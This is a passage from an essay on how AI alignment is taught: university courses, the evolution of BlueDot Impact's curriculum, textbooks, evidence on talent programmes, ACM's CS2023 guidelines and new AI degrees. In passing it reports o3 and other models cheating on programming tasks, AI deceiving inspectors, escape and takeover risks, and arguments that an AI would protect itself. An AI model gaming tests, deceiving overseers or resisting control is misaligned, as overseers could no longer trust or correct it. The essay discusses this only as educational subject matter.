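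That last subject is central to a course listed in MIT's *Spring 2026 Subjects* (2026), "AI Alignment: Moral, Political, and Computational Foundations". Its teachers, Bailey Flanigan and Bernardo Zacka, are both in the political science department. They ask how to find out what individuals and groups value and how to build those values into AI, and they compare decisions by AI with decisions by bureaucracies. The two courses hardly overlap. Niekum's course at Massachusetts differs from both, focusing on machine learning methods that fit an agent's behaviour to human wishes.

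These three courses correspond quite closely to the three meanings of "alignment" that Jha and colleagues distinguished. The Stanford course is about avoiding takeover, the MIT course about AI's effects on society, and the Massachusetts course about getting a system to do what people want. Researchers' disagreement over the definition seems to affect teaching more than disagreement over how hard the problem is.

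### Debating a paper at Princeton

Henderson's seminar shows how a teacher can grade students on disputed work without deciding who is right. From the second week, the class held two debates a week, each usually about one paper. Every student had to take part in two debates.

Before class, the audience wrote down what they liked and disliked about the paper and gave it a score, as reviewers for a conference would. In the debate, a presenter summarised the paper in at most eight minutes. Two students then argued for accepting it and two criticised it. The defenders replied to the criticisms, the whole class joined in, and the audience scored the paper again. Henderson then shared both sets of scores.

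He required the critics to say which experiments were missing, not just that the existing ones were unconvincing. The defenders could answer by pointing to a section of the paper or designing an experiment that would settle the matter. An examiner can judge how well students do this whatever she thinks of the paper.

The reading list includes a 2023 study by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI on training a strong model with answers from a weaker one. They meant this to resemble people supervising a system more capable than themselves. A critic could object that a weak model makes different mistakes from a person, and propose a test with human supervisors.

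The format is less suited to the deepest disagreement in the field. Someone who agrees with Soares may believe that no experiment on today's models would reveal much about later ones, so she has no missing experiment to name. Henderson could let critics attack a paper's relevance as well as its methods, or pair the paper with an essay that rejects its assumptions.

A change in the audience's scores shows that the debate persuaded people, but it may have persuaded them of the worse argument. One reader who recommended the course to Barak thought the debates were quite good at getting students to engage more deeply. That is only one opinion, but debates like these would have given some Harvard students the extra time they wanted to challenge contested claims.

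### A seven-week course in Japan

Tan and colleagues developed the Shibaura course after comparing what universities already offered. They found that courses outside Japan generally covered how AI systems work, what can go wrong with them, and how to test for failures. They concluded that Japanese universities put more emphasis on ethics and general knowledge of AI, and offered less technical practice.

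Their comparison was meant to be illustrative, and some of its details don't match the syllabuses. In the text, they write that students in Hazan's Princeton seminar did coding projects replicating or extending safety papers. In their table, they list readings, presentations and a final talk, and rate the seminar's technical practice as "limited". Hazan's page describes talks and student presentations, so the table is more accurate. They also date the course to 2024, a year late.

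They report that Stanford's CS 120 emphasizes interpretability and robustness. The course's own overview describes it similarly, but only three of the 19 session titles in 2024 mention either subject. They also rate the course's technical practice as required and substantial, although students could write a literature review or policy recommendations for the final project.

The contrast with Japan is also weaker than it looks because the Japanese entries are courses and seminars on ethics, social justice, governance and human-centred AI. Most of them received a "limited" rating, as did an MIT course on ethics for engineers. The comparison therefore partly shows that ethics courses contain less technical work than safety courses in any country. Japan may still have few technical safety courses, but it would be fairer to look for the same kind of course in each country.

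Thirty-five students took the Shibaura course in 2024. Most were presumably master's and doctoral students in science and engineering, though exchange students, including undergraduates, could also enrol. They worked in seven groups. A typical class lasted three and a half hours, with about 100 minutes of lectures, an hour of group discussion and half an hour of short presentations.

The first two weeks covered machine learning and simple generative models. In the third, a guest explained the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the teachers gave an overview of alignment. In week four, students presented a known type of failure, such as a model inventing facts, and proposed a way to test for it. They spent the next two weeks on alignment methods, evaluation and governance. In the last week, each group presented a plan for investigating a risk, along with a report of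 more than two pages. The plan had to identify who might be harmed, how to measure the problem and what could reduce it.

Attendance counted for 20 per cent of the mark, the midterm presentation for 30 and the final project for 50. Students planned tests but didn't have to run them, which made the course cheap and opened it to people who couldn't program. However, they would have missed the practical problems that come up in running a test, which the replications at Harvard were good at exposing.

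Nineteen students answered an anonymous questionnaire at the end of the course. They rated how far they had achieved three aims, which covered machine learning fundamentals, applications, and reasoning about ethics and safety. For each aim, 16 said they had at least somewhat achieved it and two said they had not achieved it at all. Sixteen were satisfied with the course, and 15 rated their own participation highly.

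Tan and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied students may have been more likely to reply, and that a single survey of students' opinions cannot show that the course caused any learning. They did not test students before and after the course, or have anyone mark the reports without knowing who wrote them. Depending on how the 16 students who did not reply would have answered, the share of the class who felt they had at least somewhat learned to reason about safety could be anywhere from 46 to 91 per cent.

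They still claim more than this evidence supports when they call the design effective. They also suggest that the few poor ratings were due to the course's compressed timetable, its lack of coding and students' uneven backgrounds, which is a lot to infer from two or three people. Their conclusion that such a course is feasible is much better supported. One group later turned its project into a peer-reviewed paper for a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. This shows what a strong group could do, but it is weak evidence about the average student.

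Some written comments resembled those at Harvard. Students asked for more technical material and more time for discussion, and some wanted fewer guest lectures. The teachers planned to add preparatory videos with a quiz, and live demonstrations of five to eight minutes in which an instructor would make a model fail. They also proposed tests before and after the course, which would give other universities a better reason to copy it than the satisfaction scores do.

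## The BlueDot curriculum and the first textbooks

BlueDot Impact, a British non-profit, runs a free online course that has probably taught more people about alignment than all seven of these university courses combined. The non-profit has trained more than 10,000 people across all its courses since 2022, according to its *Technical AI Safety*. No university committee approved the curriculum, and its writers have revised it repeatedly without waiting for researchers to agree.

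### From a list of courses to a course

The first attempt at a curriculum relied on courses that universities already taught. In January 2013 Louie Helm of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*, "Friendliness" being MIRI's word for alignment. He had concluded that alignment was mostly a mathematical problem, so he recommended set theory, logic, computability and quantum computing. He also recommended functional programming, a style that makes programs easier to check by machine, and hoped people would write the first self-modifying AIs that way.

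Readers complained that the list had no game theory and nothing on what human values are. Helm replied that he would have recommended many philosophy and psychology courses if most of them weren't "so horribly wrong". His list would have prepared someone well for agent foundations, but less well for experiments on the neural networks that AI companies went on to train, which nobody can check line by line.

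By 2020, people in the field usually told newcomers to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers, and talk to the researchers. Jamie Bernardi, who later co-founded BlueDot, describes the problems with this in *How Educational Courses Help Build Fields* (2024). He ran a reading group in Cambridge on technical safety papers. Newcomers gave up because they couldn't follow the discussion, and experienced members kept having to explain the same ideas.

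Dewi Erwan, the other co-founder, worked with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, on a course to prepare people for the group. They called it AGI Safety Fundamentals. When the pandemic interrupted plans for a larger course in Cambridge, Erwan opened applications online, and 230 people applied for the second run.

Some people in the field thought the course was unnecessary, because anyone serious could learn from the original papers and posts. Bernardi accepted that people who managed this were likely to become good researchers, but he thought a course would save even them a lot of time. Others feared that the course would inspire people to build AGI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bernardi thought this worry was reasonable until ChatGPT made the idea of AGI famous anyway.

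By late 2021 a single round had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators, as Ngo reported in *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*. The team then founded BlueDot Impact to work only on courses.

### The 2021 and 2026 courses compared

Ngo's 2021 course had eight weeks of reading and discussion, including an optional first week, followed by a project. The 2026 course has six units. The table shows what happened to each of the original weeks.

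| Week in 2021 | In the 2026 course |
|---|---|
| 0. Machine learning (optional) | A separate two-hour course |
| 1. Artificial general intelligence | No unit of its own; BlueDot recommends taking its AGI Strategy course first |
| 2. Goals and misalignment | Part of unit 1, "The technical challenge with AI" |
| 3. Threat models and types of solutions | Partly in unit 1, with some of the old readings now optional |
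| 4. Learning from humans | Unit 2, "Training safer models" |
| 5. Breaking tasks into parts that people can check | Part of unit 2 |
| 6. Interpretability and agent foundations | Interpretability in unit 4, "Understanding AI"; no unit on agent foundations |
| 7. AI governance | No unit of its own |
| 8. Projects | A separate follow-up course |

Unit 3 of BlueDot Impact's course, "Detecting danger", has no equivalent in the 2021 course. It covers tests of what models can do and will do, and participants choose which company's safety testing to study from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Unit 5 is "Minimising harm" and unit 6 is "Start contributing". The course now also includes AI control.

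Most of the topics that stayed in the curriculum are ones that university courses share, namely human feedback, scalable oversight and interpretability. The evidence for the problem has changed more than the topics have. In 2021, participants learned about badly specified goals from toy examples. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* readings now include METR's report on how o3 and other models cheated on real programming tasks.

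Some of the older arguments now get less attention. The 2021 readings included Nick Bostrom's argument that almost any goal would give an advanced AI a reason to gather resources and protect itself, but the 2026 readings on why it is hard to build AI safely leave it out. Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like", once required, is now optional. Newcomers therefore read more about what models have done and fewer arguments about what they might do later. This makes the course easier to defend to a sceptic but less useful for judging whether today's experiments apply to later systems, the
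 question researchers disagree about most.

BlueDot has also narrowed its audience. Ngo wanted people without machine learning experience to be able to follow the course, and included an optional first week for them. BlueDot now expects participants to know roughly how language models are trained. Participants can do the 30 hours of work over six days or six weeks. BlueDot has moved the project into its *Technical AI Safety Project*, where graduates of the course get priority.

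BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) describes one change that was not about alignment. The organisers dropped the introductory week on machine learning because participants confused it with an icebreaker session in the same week, and they moved its essential content into the first proper session.

Participants' ratings also affected the choice of readings. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, analysed 8,400 ratings, which averaged 4.27 out of 5. He had already removed one of the least popular readings, an article about the chip maker Nvidia, and was looking for a better introduction to interpretability. He could not find a good introduction to scalable oversight, so BlueDot wrote one.

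Ratings are a sensible way to find out whether a reading is clear. They are much less useful for deciding whether a line of research belongs in the course, because newcomers have little basis for judging that. Ratings can mislead even about clarity. In the following round, the interpretability session had the highest ratings but also drew the most complaints, several from people who found it too hard.

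### How agent foundations left the course

In 2021 the curriculum covered agent foundations and interpretability in the same week, and participants read two pieces about MIRI's approach. The next year Ngo moved agent foundations to a week with governance and careers. He added a note that researchers disagreed about its relevance to deep learning, the method behind today's models.

BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* (2023) gave agent foundations its own unit. But *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (Reynolds, 2023) listed governance as the default topic for the seventh week and agent foundations as an alternative, so some participants may never have studied it. BlueDot dropped the unit in 2024.

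That October, BlueDot Impact published a guide to what the course had left out because eight part-time weeks could not cover everything. The guide called agent foundations "in some ways" the basic science of alignment. It noted that future AI systems might not resemble today's, and that the field has no agreed definition of alignment. These are good reasons to teach agent foundations, but the course omitted it, along with research Evan Hubinger recommends on models that people deliberately make misaligned. An omission therefore did not mean that BlueDot considered the work worthless.

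Lack of time can't be the whole explanation. The March 2024 course had only seven learning sessions, while most of BlueDot's courses had eight. But when the organisers added a session in June, they used it for robustness to attack, AI control and machine unlearning (removing knowledge or abilities from a trained model). They said that researchers were actively working on robustness and unlearning and that participants had asked about them.

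Adam Jones, who reviewed the June round in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, then considered removing control again because there were few good readings on it, the rest of the course didn't build on it, and people could learn it later. Agent foundations would do badly on the first two criteria. Roger Grosse had run into the same lack of suitable readings at Toronto. A course organiser who needs short, clear readings will tend to favour research that already has them, regardless of its importance.

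One reader of Bernardi's essay was tempted to start a separate course on conceptual alignment because BlueDot had removed agent foundations from its curriculum. He thought the removal was reasonable, because slow theoretical work is less likely to be ready in time if advanced AI arrives soon, and because most beginners would have wondered why they were learning agent foundations. His course would be for people who had followed the subject for months or years, with one session a week to discuss the readings and another for participants to test their ideas on each other. Bernardi suggested first asking three to five experts which parts of agent foundations mattered most.

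A facilitator on the June 2024 course made a stronger complaint, that the techniques it taught did not help people understand how to address the fundamental problems of alignment. Jones reported this complaint and another, from several facilitators, that the course was unclear about its focus on catastrophic risk. He agreed with the second and planned to rewrite a session, but did not respond to the first.

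BlueDot's decision makes sense for an introductory course, since few beginners will go on to do theoretical research. The main drawback is that people with a talent for mathematics may not find out that the subject exists. Ngo had already tried a better arrangement in his follow-up course, *Alignment 201 curriculum* (2022), which let participants who had studied deep learning and reinforcement learning spend two weeks on agent foundations, the science of deep learning or how to find out what a model knows. A university could offer the same choice more easily than BlueDot, because it already has students with different preparation and a system of electives.

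### Can a curriculum do without consensus?

Bernardi wrote that total consensus on a curriculum is neither necessary nor possible. Different people will explain a field differently, and a published curriculum gives critics something specific to improve. BlueDot's history supports him, since Ngo and his successors moved agent foundations twice and then dropped it without needing anyone else's agreement, and people still took the course. This is strong evidence against the strict version of premise 4, that a course requires experts to agree on what is correct.

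But Bernardi also wanted a curriculum to get "everyone singing from the same hymn sheet". He wrote that anyone who designs one is framing the problems as they see them and helping others adopt that view. BlueDot calls its courses the main entry point to AI safety. If so, its organisers' view could become standard without other researchers agreeing to it.

The June 2024 review suggests that BlueDot wanted to pass on a particular view. Jones saw it as a common failure of the course when participants did not grasp the importance of catastrophic risks, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought they should work on. He had tried to correct this through the choice of projects. The course page, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*, openly stated this focus and noted that the course did not cover every risk or ethical concern.

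The participants may also have been too similar. In one exercise they took positions on contested statements, and Jones thought they probably agreed too much. The statements may have been too mild, or the course may have attracted like-minded people or led participants to the same views. He decided to look for more controversial statements, which would help only if the original ones were too mild.

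The psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised a more basic question about Ngo's follow-up course: why did alignment courses ignore decades of research on human values if the point was to align AI with those values? Ngo answered that most people in the field expected the hardest part to be aligning AI reliably with any goal at all. He also expected advanced AI to understand human values very well, so the problem would be getting it to act on them. Miller replied that aligning an AI with one human goal was perhaps 2 per cent of the way to reconciling the goals of all humans.

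Their disagreement resembles the one Jha and colleagues describe between people who use "alignment" to mean avoiding takeover and people who use it for AI's effects on society. Ngo's position is defensible, but he built his course around it, and a newcomer could easily mistake it for the definition of the subject.

Student groups have spread the curriculum further, as BlueDot lets them run their own versions if they follow its guidance. The University of Toronto's student group, TAISI, describes its reading list for autumn 2025 as "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's. Students in Christchurch, New Zealand, used BlueDot's materials for an eight-week course with about nine people a week, as one organiser recounts in *I made an AI safety fellowship*. The course took them around 150 hours of work. Copying lets a few volunteers teach a subject their university doesn't offer, but they are unlikely to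 have the time or expertise to question the choice of topics.

Students at MIT changed much more of the curriculum. The group MIT AI Alignment describes its spring course in MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). The course kept a distinction that Ngo taught in 2021, between outer alignment (giving a model the right goal in training) and inner alignment (getting the model to adopt that goal), and spent a week on each. It also kept a week on governance and added legal liability to it. Participants did all the work in the weekly meetings, so the course suited students who already had a full timetable.

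By summer, MAIA had replaced some of the interpretability and testing material with newer work, including research on whether models can detect that they are being tested. The group can revise its course between terms because it doesn't need a university committee's approval. The students made their own choices but left the same gap, as neither version has a week on agent foundations.

Frequent revision keeps a course up to date, but it does little to correct a bias if the same few people do the revising. According to BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision*, a single specialist may identify what a field lacks, recruit participants, design the course with outside experts and help place graduates in jobs. This is efficient, but it gives one person a lot of influence over what newcomers read and where they go next.

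Teachers can reduce this influence by choosing readings with opposing views. The first unit of Ngo's follow-up course, which BlueDot Impact still hosts, includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster and a reply, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". MIT's students must give the strongest case for and against relying on interpretability to detect deceptive AI. MAIA's recommended readings include a hopeful essay by Chris Olah and one called "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability". Readings like these show participants that the questions are disputed, which they may not learn from a list of recommended techniques.

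### Two textbooks

Alignment has textbooks even though it lacks the shared paradigm that Thomas Kuhn expected to precede them. Two of the best known are *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, and the *AI Safety Atlas*, from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA. They handle the field's disagreements differently.

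Hendrycks treats alignment as one part of a much larger subject. His first chapter divides catastrophic risks into malicious use, competition between developers, organisational failures, and AI systems that escape control. Alignment is one section of a later chapter on the safety of single AI systems, alongside monitoring, robustness and the security of the systems around the model. Other chapters cover safety engineering, complex systems, ethics, collective action problems and governance. *Self study*, a list of learning resources, describes the book as drawing on concepts from existing research fields.

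This gives a teacher plenty of settled material. Engineers agree on how to analyse hazards in an aircraft or a chemical plant, and an examiner can mark a student's analysis without having a view on superintelligence. But an AI, unlike an aircraft, might try to deceive its inspectors. Someone who agrees with Nate Soares would say that this case matters most, and that the book spends many pages on methods that fail in it and comparatively few on deception.

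The Atlas is closer to BlueDot's course. Besides risks, testing and governance, it has chapters on badly specified goals, goals that a model learns wrongly, scalable oversight and interpretability. It arranges its ideas so that each builds on earlier ones. This order makes it easier to learn from than a list of forum posts, but may also hide the separate schools of thought that Adam Shimi found in the field.

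Neither book has a chapter on agent foundations. One student group's notes on the topic, *Agent foundations*, describe half an hour spent on a chapter of another online textbook, followed by a recorded talk by Yudkowsky.

Hendrycks's book suits a broad course for students from several departments, including those who will work on policy. The Atlas suits a technical introduction to alignment, but the lecturer would need to add ethics. With either book, a lecturer who wants students to see the disagreements should also assign some of the original essays.

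### Does the field need more graduates?

BlueDot's records are among the best evidence on premise 1, that alignment needs more trained people. They show that many people will start a course. In 2022, BlueDot received 450 applications and made 342 offers. But the supply of suitable applicants was limited. For the June 2024 round, BlueDot spent about £228 on LinkedIn advertising for each applicant it accepted. Its Reddit advertisements cost about £1,575 per application, and BlueDot accepted none of the applicants they brought in.

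The table shows two measures of course completion, the share of participants who attended the last learning session and the share who submitted a project.

| Round | Attended last session | Submitted a project |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% (estimate) | 17% |
| March 2024 | 71% or 74% | 36% |
| June 2024 | 67% | 50% |

Jones gives both figures for March 2024, in different reports. Bernardi put completion at 75 to 80 per cent, but later said this was from memory. Even the lowest figure is good for a free online course, since Jones cites typical completion rates of 2 to 15 per cent for eight-week courses. BlueDot credits the rise in projects to keeping discussion groups together and giving people templates and examples. Judges considered 56 per cent of the June projects high quality, so about 28 per cent of all participants produced a high-quality project.

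Graduates' later work matters more to a funder. For BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, the organisers looked up all 342 people they had accepted in 2022. They judged that 18 had been working on AI safety when accepted. By early 2024 the number had risen to 123, or 36 per cent.

The course did not cause the whole increase. Of the 105 newcomers to the field, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in it, and BlueDot believes the course helped them find good jobs sooner. The other 20 had not said this. BlueDot thinks most of them would not be in the field without the course, though in its conclusion it says this of all 20.

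The course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £7,500 for each extra person it brought into the field if all 20 count. An Open Philanthropy grant of $40,000 for a university course would have to bring in about four people to match that. The comparison is rough because it ignores the 85 whom the course may have helped and depends on applicants having described their plans accurately.

BlueDot could have tested its estimate by looking up the 108 people it turned down. Hardly any organisation has done this. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, audited 17 programmes, including BlueDot, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. She suggested comparing applicants who scored just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should be about equally able, so a large difference in how many work on AI safety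 18 months later would probably be due to the programme. Most programmes are too small to get a clear answer alone, so ideally she would combine their data.

Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research fellowship, replied that Coefficient Giving had done detailed, unpublished evaluations of MATS. He added that the fellowship aims to speed up careers, not only to recruit people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. Other commenters wanted stronger evidence than surveys of participants, and one proposed admitting some of the best applicants at random. Kidd objected that choosing slightly weaker fellows would be a significant loss when AGI might be only a few years away.

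BlueDot's recent claims are harder to assess than its report on 2022. According to Thomas-Walters, BlueDot advertised that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but didn't define such a role or give the number of graduates. BlueDot also says on its website that hundreds of the more than 10,000 people it has trained are working to make AI go well, but 25 per cent of 10,000 would be 2,500. The two claims may refer to different courses or kinds of work, but a funder shouldn't use either to estimate what another course would achieve.

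The number of places for graduates of introductory courses has grown. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. These fellowships are a common next step after an introductory course, but they also take people from many other backgrounds. Żurek thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If so, additional junior researchers are what it needs least, and another introductory course would mainly increase competition for the same posts.

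Employers still have trouble hiring. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers. Premise 1 therefore holds more for people with certain abilities than for people who know only the basics of the subject.

Hiring managers told BlueDot that applicants often lacked critical thinking, clear writing and "research taste", the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones. Jones thought the course taught participants the facts very well but usually improved their research taste only from "poor" to "okay". A course of a few dozen hours can hardly do more. Universities have years to teach these abilities, especially to doctoral students, but their students would need supervision from experienced alignment researchers, who are scarce.

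## Computing: a curriculum set by committee, and the new AI degrees

A few people at BlueDot decide what its alignment course contains, whereas in computer science, committees recommend what students should learn. Professional societies have published these recommendations since 1968, and have kept revising them because the subject kept changing and computer scientists never fully agreed. The AI chapter of the current version doesn't cover alignment, and the AI degrees that universities announced in 2026 are more likely to require ethics than safety.

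### Whether computer science was a subject

In the early 1960s it wasn't obvious that computing should be a separate university subject. Hemmendinger's *The ACM and IEEE-CS Guidelines for Undergraduate CS Education* describes several studies from those years that tried to define the subject, name it and work out how it fitted into the mathematics curriculum.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, asked a committee under William Atchison of the University of Maryland to recommend a curriculum. In 1965 the committee published a preliminary report arguing that computer science was a discipline. The report defined it very broadly, as concerned with information in the way that physics is concerned with energy. The final report, Curriculum 68, followed three years later. ACM later recorded that the National Science Foundation, an American government funder, had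 provided money for it. Curriculum 68 set out eight required courses, including programming languages, data structures and discrete structures (roughly, the mathematics of sets, logic and graphs).

Universities adopted much of the committee's curriculum. In 1971 Gerald Engel surveyed 26 institutions that offered doctorates in computing and found that between 22 and 25 of them taught each of the eight courses or something similar. The courses were less common for undergraduates. Only 14 of the institutions had an undergraduate programme, and five of the eight courses were available in only seven to nine of those programmes. The survey doesn't show how many departments would have taught these courses anyway, since the committee was writing for universities that already offered computing.

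Critics thought the curriculum too mathematical, and one trade magazine complained that it excluded business students. The next version, in 1978, put programming at the centre and moved discrete mathematics out of the core, where no course required university mathematics. In 1986 a group of teachers from liberal arts colleges called that version obsolete because it neglected the principles of the subject. The 1991 version was meant to restore them, but the committee for the 2001 revision surveyed about 150 departments and found that many still used the 1978 courses. It then moved discrete mathematics back into the core.

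Computer scientists argued for more than thirty years about how much mathematics their students needed, and departments taught computing throughout. An alignment degree would face much the same argument over whether to require the mathematics behind agent foundations. But computing examiners could check whether a student's program ran or a proof was correct, whatever they thought of the curriculum, and there is no such check for the hardest questions in alignment.

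Hemmendinger thinks Curriculum 68 had a significant influence on early programmes but is less sure that its successors did. He suggests that the 1978 version reflected what departments had come to teach as much as it changed their teaching.

### Knowledge areas and core hours

The current guidelines, CS2023, come from a joint task force of ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They divide computer science into 17 knowledge areas, such as operating systems and security. Each area contains knowledge units, which list topics and what students should be able to do with them.

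ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) explains how the committee ranked the topics in three groups. Every graduate must know the "CS Core" topics, the "KA Core" is for students who study an area in depth, and the remaining topics are optional. The committee estimated the classroom hours needed for the first two groups. The CS Core takes 270 hours, or about seven 40-hour courses.

| Knowledge area | Required hours | Share of total |
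|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and statistics | 55 | 20% |
| Software development fundamentals | 43 | 16% |
| Algorithms | 32 | 12% |
| Programming languages | 21 | 8% |
| Society, ethics and the profession | 18 | 7% |
| Artificial intelligence | 12 | 4% |
| Security | 6 | 2% |
| The other ten areas | 83 | 31% |

Core hours had grown from 280 in 2001 to 308 in 2013, which was hard on small departments. The 2013 guidelines let departments skip a fifth of the 143 less essential hours, so the cut to 270 lowered the real minimum only from about 279 hours to 270.

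A new subject has to compete for teaching time. The committee considered making data science a separate area but decided against it because the existing areas already covered its computing topics. Alignment researchers who asked for a separate area would probably get a similar answer.

### What CS2023 requires on AI, ethics and safety

The 2013 guidelines did not include AI among the topics that every department had to cover in full. CS2023 requires 16 hours of AI, including four shared with algorithms and mathematics, according to Eaton and Epstein's *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*. Eaton chaired the AI committee, and Epstein was a member. Five of the 16 hours are on search (how a program looks through possible solutions), four on machine learning, and three on applications and their effects on society. The rest introduce AI and ways of representing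 knowledge.

The ACM (2024) guidelines double the total hours for society, ethics and the profession from 2013, with 18 required and 14 more recommended for deeper study. The committee also wanted ethics taught within technical courses, and wrote that a department should have a strong practical reason for confining it to one separate course.

Two of the required hours cover methods for ethical analysis. The report says that no single ethical framework is the best, and asks students to engage with several. This is a good counterexample to premise 4, that a course can be built only where experts agree on what is correct. Computing's main professional societies made a topic compulsory while acknowledging that it has no agreed theory. They also admitted that most computing teachers are not moral philosophers. A department adding alignment would likewise be short of qualified teachers.

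ACM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the AI chapter of the CS2023 curriculum guidelines, does not mention alignment or AI safety by name. The closest required topic is "human autonomy and oversight", which shares three hours with fairness, privacy, sustainability, generative models and a worked application. Some relevant techniques are optional, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour, and methods for explaining a model's outputs. Elsewhere in the guidelines, "safety" mostly means the reliability of software and the wellbeing of its users.

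A lecturer can still teach alignment within these requirements. One compulsory topic is how to deal with problems the designer has not fully specified, and o3's cheating on its programming task would fit well there. But nothing in the AI chapter would prompt a lecturer who hadn't already heard of reward hacking to include it.

### How the committee settled arguments

The AI committee published its replies to the main comments on its drafts, which show how it made decisions without waiting for everyone to agree. One dispute was about constraint satisfaction, a way of solving problems such as Sudoku or timetabling in which the answer has to obey a set of rules. The draft had made it optional. One critic found 53 articles in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* with the term in their titles, compared with one for beam search, a technique the draft recommended. The critic also pointed out that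 constraint satisfaction had its own journal, conference and association. ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report* (2023) records that the committee moved the topic into the KA Core and raised the hours for search at that level from four to six.

The committee turned down other requests. A professor who had also worked in industry called the draft "very archaic" and wrote that students who followed it could not get a job in AI. The committee replied that the core was a minimum and that students who wanted an AI career would take further courses. ACM's *Version Beta Revision Report* (2023) records that, in an earlier round, reviewers asked for separate units on AI ethics and human-centred AI. The committee refused because it thought existing units covered most of this. It later added an hour to the unit on applications and society, after one person asked for more on ethics and another for more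 on generative models.

Neither log records anyone asking for alignment to be included. The logs contain only the main comments, but they suggest that the committee left alignment out because nobody pressed for it, rather than because the committee had examined the subject and found it too unsettled. The final round of comments took place in October 2023 among the members of AAAI and a related group of AI educators, so alignment researchers could have raised the subject then.

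The guidelines appear about once a decade, so the next edition may not come until the 2030s. A funder could act sooner by paying for a committee of alignment researchers to recommend the contents of one 40-hour course, much as the National Science Foundation paid for computing recommendations in the 1960s. The Singapore Consensus already lists research problems without ranking them, but a fixed number of hours would force the committee to choose, because each hour on interpretability would leave one less for agent foundations. If the committee also published the objections it received and its replies, lecturers could see where researchers disagreed and depart from the recommendations when they found an objection convincing.

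### The AI degrees announced in 2026

Universities have already created AI degrees without waiting for the next guidelines. ACM's report describes AI as the latest subject to split off from computer science, after software engineering, data science and security. A new degree has more room for alignment than a crowded computer science programme, but its designers don't have to include alignment.

The University of Chicago's *UChicago launches new master's degree in applied AI* (2026) describes a nine-month degree with four core courses and five electives. Three of the core courses cover foundations, advanced systems, and leadership and "value creation" with AI. The fourth covers AI security, safety and governance, so every student will study safety, but it is unclear from the announcement whether the course includes alignment.

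Students on the new undergraduate AI degree at the University of Southern California must take a term-long ethics course. According to the Los Angeles Times, the course covers who is responsible when a self-driving car injures someone, how bias gets into policing algorithms, and the human labour behind systems that companies advertise as automated. These are good questions, but a student could answer all of them without considering whether a capable model might pursue a goal that its developers didn't intend.

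The University of Maryland (2026) announced two undergraduate degrees in June. Its release refers repeatedly to ethics and responsibility, but not to safety or alignment. The table compares what the universities have announced.

| Degree | First students | Safety or ethics in the announced programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, master's in applied AI | Autumn 2027 | One of four core courses, on security, safety and governance |
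| USC, artificial intelligence | Autumn 2026 | A required term-long ethics course, with ethics in other courses too |
| San Diego State, AI and human responsibility | 2025 | Courses on AI ethics, and on technology and the body |
| Maryland, human-centred AI | Autumn 2026 | Emphasis on ethics throughout; ethics and governance also available as specialisations |
| Maryland, computational structures for AI systems | Autumn 2027 | No required course named; "AI, society and decision making" is one specialisation |

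Press releases for new AI degrees show what universities think will attract students and reassure parents. At present that seems to be ethics, which nearly all the programmes in the Los Angeles Times article require. But the announcements are a poor guide to what happens in the classroom, and a Maryland lecturer may well teach alignment in a course on generative AI.

*Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris, 2026) examined six courses that cover both AI systems and their effects on society. Those with the strongest social criticism often did not fully explain the technical causes of the harms they discussed, while the more technical ones gave less attention to governance and to how people use the systems. Six courses are too few to generalise from, but the finding suggests that alignment would need its own technical sessions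 even in a degree with plenty of ethics.

### One week in a general course

A lecturer can add a week on alignment without waiting for a new degree. The University of Texas at Austin did this in an AI course that is open to students of any subject and requires no programming. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (Xu, Procko and colleagues, 2025) lists "AI Alignment and Existential Threats" as the topic for week 13 of 14.

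In a typical week, students watched short recorded lectures with multiple-choice questions, discussed readings online and joined a live class with the professor. At the end of the course, each student wrote a three-to-five-page report on an AI tool, examining one serious risk in depth. The alignment week had no assignment of its own, so students would have had to write about alignment only if they chose a related risk for this report.

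The main advantage of such a course is its reach. Of the 213 students who took it, 206 finished, about three times the enrolment of Barak's Harvard seminar, and they did not need to be able to run machine learning experiments. Students liked the course, but the survey covered lectures, readings and assignments in general, so it does not show what they learned about alignment.

The recorded lectures came from an earlier version of the course, taught in autumn 2023. If the alignment lecture was among them, it predates the 2025 experiments by Betley and MacDiarmid on how bad behaviour spreads in a model. Recordings let one professor reach hundreds of students cheaply, but someone has to replace them as the evidence changes.

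Yusuf Pisan put alignment at the start of his introductory AI course at the University of Washington Bothell. In the first week of spring 2026, his 46 students played *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game by Frank Lantz in which the player acts as an AI that makes as many paperclips as possible and eventually turns everything else into paperclips too. They recorded their progress in a shared spreadsheet and wrote two or three pages about it. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework*, describes five prompts for this paper:

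- how an agent with almost any goal comes to want the same intermediate things, such as resources
- the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal
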